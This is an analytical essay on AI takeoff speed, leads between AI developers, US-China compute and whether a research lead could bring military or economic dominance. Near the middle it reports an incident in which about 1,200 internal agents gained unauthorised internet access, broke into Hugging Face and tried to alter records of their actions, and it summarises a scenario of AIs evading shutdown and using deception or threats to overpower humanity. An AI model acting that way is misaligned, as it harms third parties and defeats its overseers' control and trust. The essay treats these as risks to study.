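Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, in the same way as r. He puts the return for efficiency at 1.07, since efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of researchers at leading labs. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half of the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this trend with the spread of lengths among METR's own tasks and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part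 of this progress that came from more computing power, he estimates a return of 3.45.

Both returns are above one, but very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing which uncertainty matters most. None of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

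The copies in the running example can do all of a top researcher's work, so only the efficiency condition would apply to them. That condition held in 56% of the simulations. But a return of 1.07 is so close to one that progress would accelerate only very gradually. At λ = 0.6, software efficiency would have to double about 25 times before the pace of progress doubled. The speed of takeoff would then depend almost entirely on the initial jump.

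Tadepalli's model makes an explosion look more likely than it should by leaving out experiment compute. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Links between software and hardware

Even if software improvements alone can't sustain an acceleration, they might do so in combination with advances in other fields. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). For example, better AI software can help design better chips, which can run more copies of the AI to improve the software further. AI can also raise economic output, which pays for more chips.

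Cunningham and colleagues set out the mathematics for two linked fields. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in hardware raises the rate of hardware improvement by 0.6%. Both figures are below 1%, so neither field could keep accelerating alone. They fall short by 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. If a 1% improvement in either field also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.4%, these two cross-effects multiply to 0.16. Because 0.16 is larger than 0.12, the two fields together keep accelerating.

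Adding links therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, though it could be slow. A developer can use better software almost immediately, but new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. An acceleration that depended on hardware might unfold over years, even if progress from software alone soon slowed. The slower pace would give governments and rivals more time to respond.

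### Generation time

All these models treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to build and train a system before that system can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It could be seconds for an AI that rewrites its own instructions, months for a new training run, or decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

In the continuous model, an r above one implies infinite progress in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this cannot happen if every generation takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of generations would fit into any finite period, and each would bring a finite improvement. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. For example, if generations took two years, one year, six months and so on,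 the whole infinite series would take four years.

Ord thinks it unlikely that generation times could shrink that far. He expects progress to accelerate while AI shortens each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as software approaches its limits. This makes a takeoff within days much less likely, at least if the important improvements require new training runs. If each generation took at least a month, the developer could complete only about 12 in a year.

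Twelve generations could still bring enormous change. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level. A level of 2 then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million in four generations, or one year at three months each, though the model never reaches a singularity. Ord also stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

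Ord adds that measurements over a short period can't show whether an explosion has begun. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be faster than exponential, but it need not lead to a singularity. Outsiders therefore need to know more than the size of each improvement, and he suggests that leading labs also report their generation times.

### How many years could fit into one

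Davidson and Houlden's forecast combines an initial jump, later acceleration and eventual limits. They imagine a developer that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a central estimate of 8. Five AI researchers they cite estimate that overall AI progress would initially become 2 to 20 times as fast.

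One of their methods assumes that labour and experiment compute contribute equally and that λ is 0.6. In the running example, by this method, 20 million copies at human speed would make software progress about 13 times as fast, and 200,000 copies at 100 times human speed would make it about 32 times as fast. Both figures fall within their range.

They then simulate what follows, assuming that the developer gets no more chips and that people never pause the work to check it. A "year of progress" in their forecast means the AI progress of a recent year, half from software and half from computing power. Software alone therefore has to deliver six years of its usual improvement to produce three years of progress.

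| Amount of progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. A similar advance starting from systems that already matched top researchers would probably produce AI well beyond human ability in many fields. Aschenbrenner forecasts a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, which is equivalent to about five years of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden's odds for that would be somewhere between 20% and 60%.

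They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Even 10 years of progress in one year would require software to be far from its limits now, and returns to stay high for most of the way there. They describe the model as a rough calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages, which depend on many subjective guesses.

Other forecasts have been more cautious. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave it an 8% chance. Those odds now look low, since METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are already advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

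A gradual speed-up of this kind could use up the easier improvements and make the later jump smaller. Davidson and Houlden also modelled a gradual transition to full automation, and still found it likely that more than three years of progress would happen in one year.

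## How far ahead of its rivals a leader would get

A developer that made three years of progress in one year would gain no lead over a rival that did the same in that year. In the running example, if a rival also automates its research and runs 2 million copies, the developer's 20 million give it only ten times as many researchers. That would give it about five times the rival's pace if the duplication exponent, λ, is 0.7, but only 2.5 times if λ is 0.4.

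These figures leave out experiments. If both developers had the same number of chips for experiments, the leader's extra copies would help even less. With equal weights and σ = 0.83, research effort would rise about ninefold for the rival with its 2 million copies and 14-fold for the leader, so the leader would progress only about 20% to 35% faster. But a developer with ten times the copies probably has ten times the chips for experiments too. In Whitfill and Wu's production function, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research effort by ten whatever σ is, so the leader would again progress 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the rival. A shortage of experiment compute can therefore slow both developers greatly without changing the ratio of their speeds.

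### Leads in time

If two developers have equal chips and are otherwise identical except that one is four months behind, it stays four months behind at any pace of progress, but the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. At today's pace, with software efficiency doubling about every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. At ten times that pace, four months bring as much progress as 40 months do today, so the leader's software is nearly 500 times as efficient, and the leader could run nearly 500 times as many copies on the same chips. Ord warns that such a widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

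The gap would narrow if progress slowed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that progress becomes eight times as fast when copies replace people, then falls back to its old pace over 22 months. When the follower automates its own research, four months after the leader, the leader's software is about 24 times as efficient as the follower's. That ratio falls to about three a year after the leader automates, and to about two after 22 months, close to where it started. The leader would be more than ten times ahead for only about four months.

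A follower with fewer chips also falls further behind in time, because it takes longer to make the same progress. The table shows how much later the follower would reach the level the leader reached one year after automating its research. This assumes that the follower automates its own research four months after the leader does and learns nothing from the leader.

| Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Delay at λ = 0.4 | Delay at λ = 0.7 |
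|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 months | 4 months |
| One half | 8 months | 11 months |
| One seventh | 18 months | 39 months |
| One tenth | 22 months | 52 months |

By the same arithmetic, a follower with twice the leader's chips would overtake it about 10 months after the leader automated if λ is 0.7, or about 17 months after if λ is 0.4. Chip counts can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's was probably growing faster as it caught up in revenue and funding.

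### How far apart developers are now

Some of the best data on gaps compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher raised the estimate to six months.

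The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 8 points corresponds to a roughly 3.4-fold gain in efficiency.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on particular skills: 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

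Lags measured this way show how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the score of a 3.4-month-old closed model in June 2026. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. A follower with fewer chips could need much longer than 3.4 months to close that nine-point gap.

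The leading American companies are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, while the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 152. The margins of error are several points wide, so the four American companies might have been level. OpenAI took the top score from Google in December 2025, lost it to Google in February and regained it in March. A company could still have had a longer lead in models it had not released.

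### Chips in the United States and China

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang estimates that the leading American labs are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If a leading Chinese developer had one seventh of its American rival's chips, the earlier table implies that even a four-month lag could grow to between 18 and 39 months.

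But a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much any one developer can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind the United States despite having a fifth as much computing power, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's at barely 1%. China could catch up, or even take the lead, by concentrating more of its chips in one project.

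Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. They also use smuggled chips, which do not appear in official sales. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. If all of that went to a single project, the project would have nearly twice the 1.1 million that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in autumn 2025. Scattered chips of different makes would be hard to combine for one large training run, but copies of an AI researcher could run on them in separate places.

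Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign governments could cut off access to these chips more easily than to chips already in China.

The gap between the largest individual American and Chinese sites is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it held. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data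 centre, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Of the Chinese sites they examined closely, only two others were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

If one developer ran its research on Colossus 2 and another on Horinger, with equally good software, the first would progress about three to six times as fast. That ratio may last for some time, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s at Horinger by early 2028.

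How far a leader would get ahead of its Chinese rivals depends heavily on whether China can import chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

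### What closes a gap and what keeps it open

Followers rarely have to repeat all of a leader's work. Researchers publish papers, release models and take what they know to new employers. A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, or steal the stronger model. Even without inside information, a successful product shows it that an approach works. These channels probably help explain why Chinese developers are only months behind despite having far fewer chips.

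Automating research would weaken some of the ways rivals catch up. Copies of an AI researcher don't change employers as human researchers do, and fewer people would understand the newest methods. If a developer used its best model only for its own research, rivals couldn't distil it by training their own models on its answers.

Theft, however, would become more valuable. A thief who copied the model's files would gain everything except the chips to run it. In the running example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could immediately start 2 million stolen copies, each as capable as the leader's own. The rival would catch up at once, but unless it also stole the next model, it would fall behind again because the leader would progress 2.5 to 5 times as fast.

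Chinese developers have helped spread methods by releasing strong open-weight models, but Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful of these models to stop being freely downloadable. Developers elsewhere would then learn less from them, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how far behind China was.

Export controls limit a rival's access to chips but do not stop it from learning the leader's methods. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten those controls and disrupt distillation by Chinese labs. It argues that the United States has limited time to lock in a large lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in both policies.

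A developer that keeps its best model to itself also gives up sales, while rivals that sell theirs can use the money to buy more chips.

### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage without a very sudden takeoff, which many people think is necessary. He started from Christiano's suggestion that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, Kokotajlo argued, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

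Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics usually say no project can do. In his simple model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. The leader can use everything the others publish as well as its own secrets, so it can keep its lead while making only a small share of all discoveries. He also expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a slow takeoff at 30% or more.

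In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later explained that this argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that its rivals lack, a lead of three years. If everyone then becomes ten times as fast, rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If 90% of the 1,000 ideas it now gains each year come from public sources, it adds only 100 secrets a year and would need 27 years to get from 300 to 3,000, even if its rivals kept no secrets of their own.

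One reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, but the leader in this example would still fall short. If a lead of 30 years, or 3,000 ideas, was decisive at the old pace, a lead of 300 ideas would not be decisive at either pace.

The correction matters less for a developer whose own copies make most of its discoveries. If progress is ten times as fast as today and the leader shares nothing, a follower four months behind lacks 40 months of progress at today's pace. If half of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that both can use at once, the follower lacks 20 months of progress, and if 90% does, it lacks only four. Kokotajlo still thinks that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

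He and his readers also discussed whether secrets would spread as quickly as before. If research becomes ten times as fast but spies and departing employees spread secrets no faster, a leader can accumulate more secrets before they leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

Rivals could respond by pooling their work. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be difficult because AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face, but that obstacle is weaker once copies do the research. Two rivals that each had as many chips as the leader would together have twice as many, enough to overcome a four-month lead within 10 to 17 months if they coordinated well. The leader might be able to use its advantage before then.

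Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of a government instead of fighting it, for example by using advanced technology to lobby.

Another reader pointed out that each capability has its own easy discoveries, so developers with different priorities may advance quickly in different fields. A developer could then be years ahead of its rivals in one capability, by today's standards, and behind them in another.

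## What a research lead does for military and economic power

Premise 5 is that a lead in AI research becomes an economic and military advantage. Better software gives a developer or a state power over others only once it produces something they can't resist, such as control of their computers, stronger weapons, a much larger industry or command of a government.

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage, complete world domination, is very hard to meet. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a weaker standard, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. Sotala was writing about AI systems that act on their own, and argued that such a system would not have to be superhuman at everything and might need only one crucial capability, such as cyberwarfare,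 biological warfare or social manipulation. The level of capability required would depend on the defences the system faced.

Only one actor can dominate the world, but several can have a major strategic advantage at once. By Sotala's definition, the leaders of the largest nuclear powers already have one, though none dominates the others. A developer whose copies designed a weapon of mass destruction could become extremely dangerous, and perhaps deter attacks on itself, without being able to make other countries obey it.

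### Whether numbers are enough

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that human-level AIs could overpower humanity, largely because there would be so many of them. His scenario has several hundred million copies, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent hardware for more copies. The 20 million copies in the running example would start at only about 0.4% of the working-age population.

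Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, so his argument depends on much more than research. The table compares the case he imagines, in which AIs act against everyone's wishes, with one in which a developer commands its own copies.

| What they need | How AIs acting alone might get it | A developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Contact one another and wait for a good opportunity | Can instruct its copies, if they obey |
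| Servers safe from shutdown | Have human allies rent them, or hide on a company's machines | Already has servers, but its government could seize them |
| Human help | Use payment, promises, deception or threats | Has employees, who could refuse or report it |
| Money | Trade on financial markets or sell inventions | Has customers and investors |
| Factories and weapons | Build them, or take control of existing ones | Would have to buy or build them without alarming its government |

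A developer starts with some of these things, but its position is worse because other companies and governments run copies too. Karnofsky assumes that AIs around the world join forces. If they don't, those other copies reduce the advantage the developer gets from its own. Twenty million copies would be a far greater advantage in a world that had held back from using AI than in one where rivals and police forces ran billions of similar systems.

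### Cyber operations

The copies can act most directly by attacking other computers. They don't need a factory to turn a discovery into an attack, and they can often find out within minutes whether the attack works.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Digital signatures let computers verify that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a group of AI agents working with one researcher needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. One agent rejected the key idea as unworkable before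 a second found a way to use it, so some overlap between copies was useful.

The result shows that copies can do research with obvious military value, but it gave no one any power. No one had deployed HAWK, its larger keys remain impractical to attack, and Anthropic warned the designers before publishing. A state seeking an advantage would need to find a comparable flaw in a system its rivals used and keep it secret. It would also have to know that the flaw was real. In a second project, the model worked for a week to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. An attack that can be run from start to finish, like the one on HAWK, is much easier to check.

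Most real attacks rely on more ordinary weaknesses. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. It found that the agents made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This suggests that adding more copies would bring diminishing returns against a well-defended target, because attackers gain nothing by searching further once they have found its few remaining weaknesses.

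Newer models may change this assessment. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Britain's cyber chief expects AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News's *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

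Defenders can use copies too, and Chan and colleagues note that cyber threats and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI. But defenders have to install each fix on every vulnerable machine, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. An NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, partly because autonomous defences are still immature.

Chan and colleagues also cite cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. To bring world domination, though, a cyberattack would have to disable a rival's most important forces all at once and keep them disabled until the attacker had won by other means. The attacker couldn't rehearse this on the real systems without risking discovery.

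The copies might also disobey their developer. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents security tests to complete separately. The agents set up a message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Agents that can do this have offensive ability, but it adds to a developer's power only if the developer can control them.

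### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

Copies could design weapons quickly, but someone would still have to test, build and deploy them. Suppose a new missile takes two years to design, one to test and three to manufacture in useful numbers. If copies made the design work 100 times as fast and changed nothing else, the missile would take just over four years instead of six. Copies could shorten the other steps by simulating tests or planning better factories, though probably by much less. Some weapons are exceptions. A software update that lets existing drones fly in coordinated swarms, for example, could reach a whole fleet in days.

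A state seeking a decisive advantage would also have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers can survive mainly because they are hard to find. As long as a country keeps such a force, any state that tries to conquer it risks losing its own cities, even if the attacker has far better conventional weapons.

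Technology may be eroding this protection. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. AI could make them more vulnerable still by combining satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings to track launchers and submarines. It could also help an attacker disrupt the communications leaders use to order retaliation, or improve defences against the few missiles that survived.

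Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more sceptical. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), they doubt that AI would let a state count on destroying or blocking all of a rival's weapons. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so a better algorithm can't find a submarine if no sensor has picked up a trace of it. The threatened country can also respond with decoys, quieter submarines, more launchers or back-up communications.

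The attacker has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 100 weapons, and an attack has an independent chance of destroying each one, the results would be:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 95% to 99% would be a remarkable technical achievement, but the attacker would still probably face retaliation. The attacker's odds would improve if one flaw could disable every weapon at once, which is why attacks on command systems worry strategists so much. But the attacker would then be risking its own cities on a single method it had never fully tested.

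I think a research lead of months would be unlikely to overcome a large second-strike force, but a lead equivalent to decades of progress might, especially against a country with few nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is probably the clearest modern case of a research lead in a field that might have decided a war, but it did not bring world domination. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and began blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year.

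One reason is that America had very few bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Only around 30 of its bombers could carry them that year, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble each one. Most of the bomb's cost was in production. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made its nuclear material took more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons took about 4%. Adding thousands of researchers at Los Alamos would therefore not have increased the number of bombs in proportion.

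In May 1949 a US military committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe. The estimated death toll from the bombing was below Sotala's threshold of ten million, although the wider war might have reached it.

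America also chose not to use its full advantage. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1947, and neither its public nor most of its leaders wanted another war. A more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and issued ultimatums, so the case doesn't rule out that a monopoly could bring domination.

An AI lead could also be broader than the atomic one, because the United States had only one new weapon, while a developer with millions of copies might keep inventing new weapons and better ways to manufacture them. But if the copies sped up only research, the leader could have very few of its new weapons in service when rivals began to catch up, much as the United States had very few atomic bombs in 1946.

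### Industrial growth

Industry could remove that limit if machines could build more machines without human workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work using the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year.

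Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories need new workers. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks, so investors would have strong reasons to build more. Binder expects slower growth at first because the economy has few autonomous robots and few machines that make them. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

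Shortages of parts could slow the start further. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot output to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years would require parts makers to expand enormously.

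Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. At the same rate, the best closed models' current four-month lead over the best open-weight models would bring about 26% more production. His forecast also assumes no new science, so the country with the most AI researchers would not necessarily grow fastest. Factories, energy supplies and permission to build could matter more. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might fall behind in building advanced AI but still lead in industrial growth.

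A small industrial lead could become decisive if larger economies also grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. After full automation, a country could invest its output in more robots and AI, which would produce more output to invest. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. In the simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output:

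Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Suppose each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year at first, while the other starts with 40% and grows at 4%. The larger bloc has 69% of output after 10 years and 93% after 16. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, its share would have stayed at 60%.

This result depends on the blocs not trading. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Reaching that share is plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United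 States and its allies already have more than half.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. AI firms would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A German manufacturer could use American AI to build robots in Germany, which could then build more robots. A government that blocked such sales would have to accept lower output at first and overrule its own companies. Automated research would leak less, as one reader points out in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, but rivals could still take apart any robot or chip the leader sold.

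Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to exceed that. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would have to double its capital every month. Doubling once a year would give it only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought considers success unlikely but not absurd, and later judged it more plausible for a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion.

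All these forecasts are speculative. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much, and it deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

### Power within a state

Someone trying to seize a country from within doesn't have to defeat its nuclear weapons or outproduce its rivals, but they usually need many soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and engineers to keep essential services running. In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

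AI labour could weaken this check. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the human support a group needs to take or keep power. Copies could do the work of officials who resigned in protest, monitor opponents, and plan operations that no human staff member knew enough about to expose. Binder adds that governments have long depended on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and citizens have used that dependence to demand a say. A government with automated industry and weapons would need them less, much as rulers with large oil revenues do now.

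A group would need a smaller technological lead to seize power in its own country than to conquer foreign powers, because it would have to overcome only domestic institutions. Large numbers of copies would also help directly, because running a modern state takes an enormous amount of routine work. But the copies would have to obey the group rather than the law, and the group would still need physical force. Until robots could replace most soldiers and police, some of them could refuse to take part. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies could also have their own AI systems and might notice the attempt.

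The leaders of a successful coup in a major country would inherit its weapons. This would not bring them world domination, but in a nuclear state it could by itself give them a major strategic advantage. They could also force companies to stop selling technology abroad, which Forethought thinks is one way a country might outgrow the rest of the world.

### How fast new technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that advances in AI methods bring power much more slowly than many forecasters assume. Developers must first turn a method into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. Electric motors, for example, brought factories limited gains until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially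 slow where mistakes could be dangerous. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people allow it to control.

If they are right, a developer could be far ahead in research for years while the economy and armed forces around it changed little. Meanwhile, rivals could learn its methods. Human decisions would add to the delay. MacAskill illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. Leaders with so little time to understand a new weapon might reasonably refuse to rely on it.

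Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, since businesses could give them work without first redesigning everything. This is plausible for office work, but less so for factories and armies, which would need new equipment.

A stronger reply is that a leader may not need society to adopt its technology. It could concentrate its copies on one decisive field. A military cyber unit, for example, could start using a new system immediately, even if hospitals and schools took much longer. The least cautious users also adopt technology first. The attacks that the NCSC reported spread within months, because criminals had no regulators to satisfy and little to lose from an AI's mistakes.

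The argument from slow adoption is therefore much stronger for economic power than for cyber operations. But a lead in one field is enough only if that field is decisive, and people have been wrong about that before. Nuclear weapons looked decisive in 1945, when only one country had them. A leader that could break into almost any network would still have to worry about a rival's submarines at sea, whose crews might be able to launch their missiles even after losing contact with home.

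## How beliefs about copies affect the race

Before anyone knows what 20 million copies of a top AI researcher can do, a developer close to automating its research has to decide how many chips to buy and how long to test each new system. These decisions depend on what it expects the copies to do. If its leaders think that the first developer to automate its research will dominate the others, they have a reason to cut testing short, and so do rivals who think the same, even if the copies later turn out to add little.

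### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

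Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by x. The gain and the loss balance when

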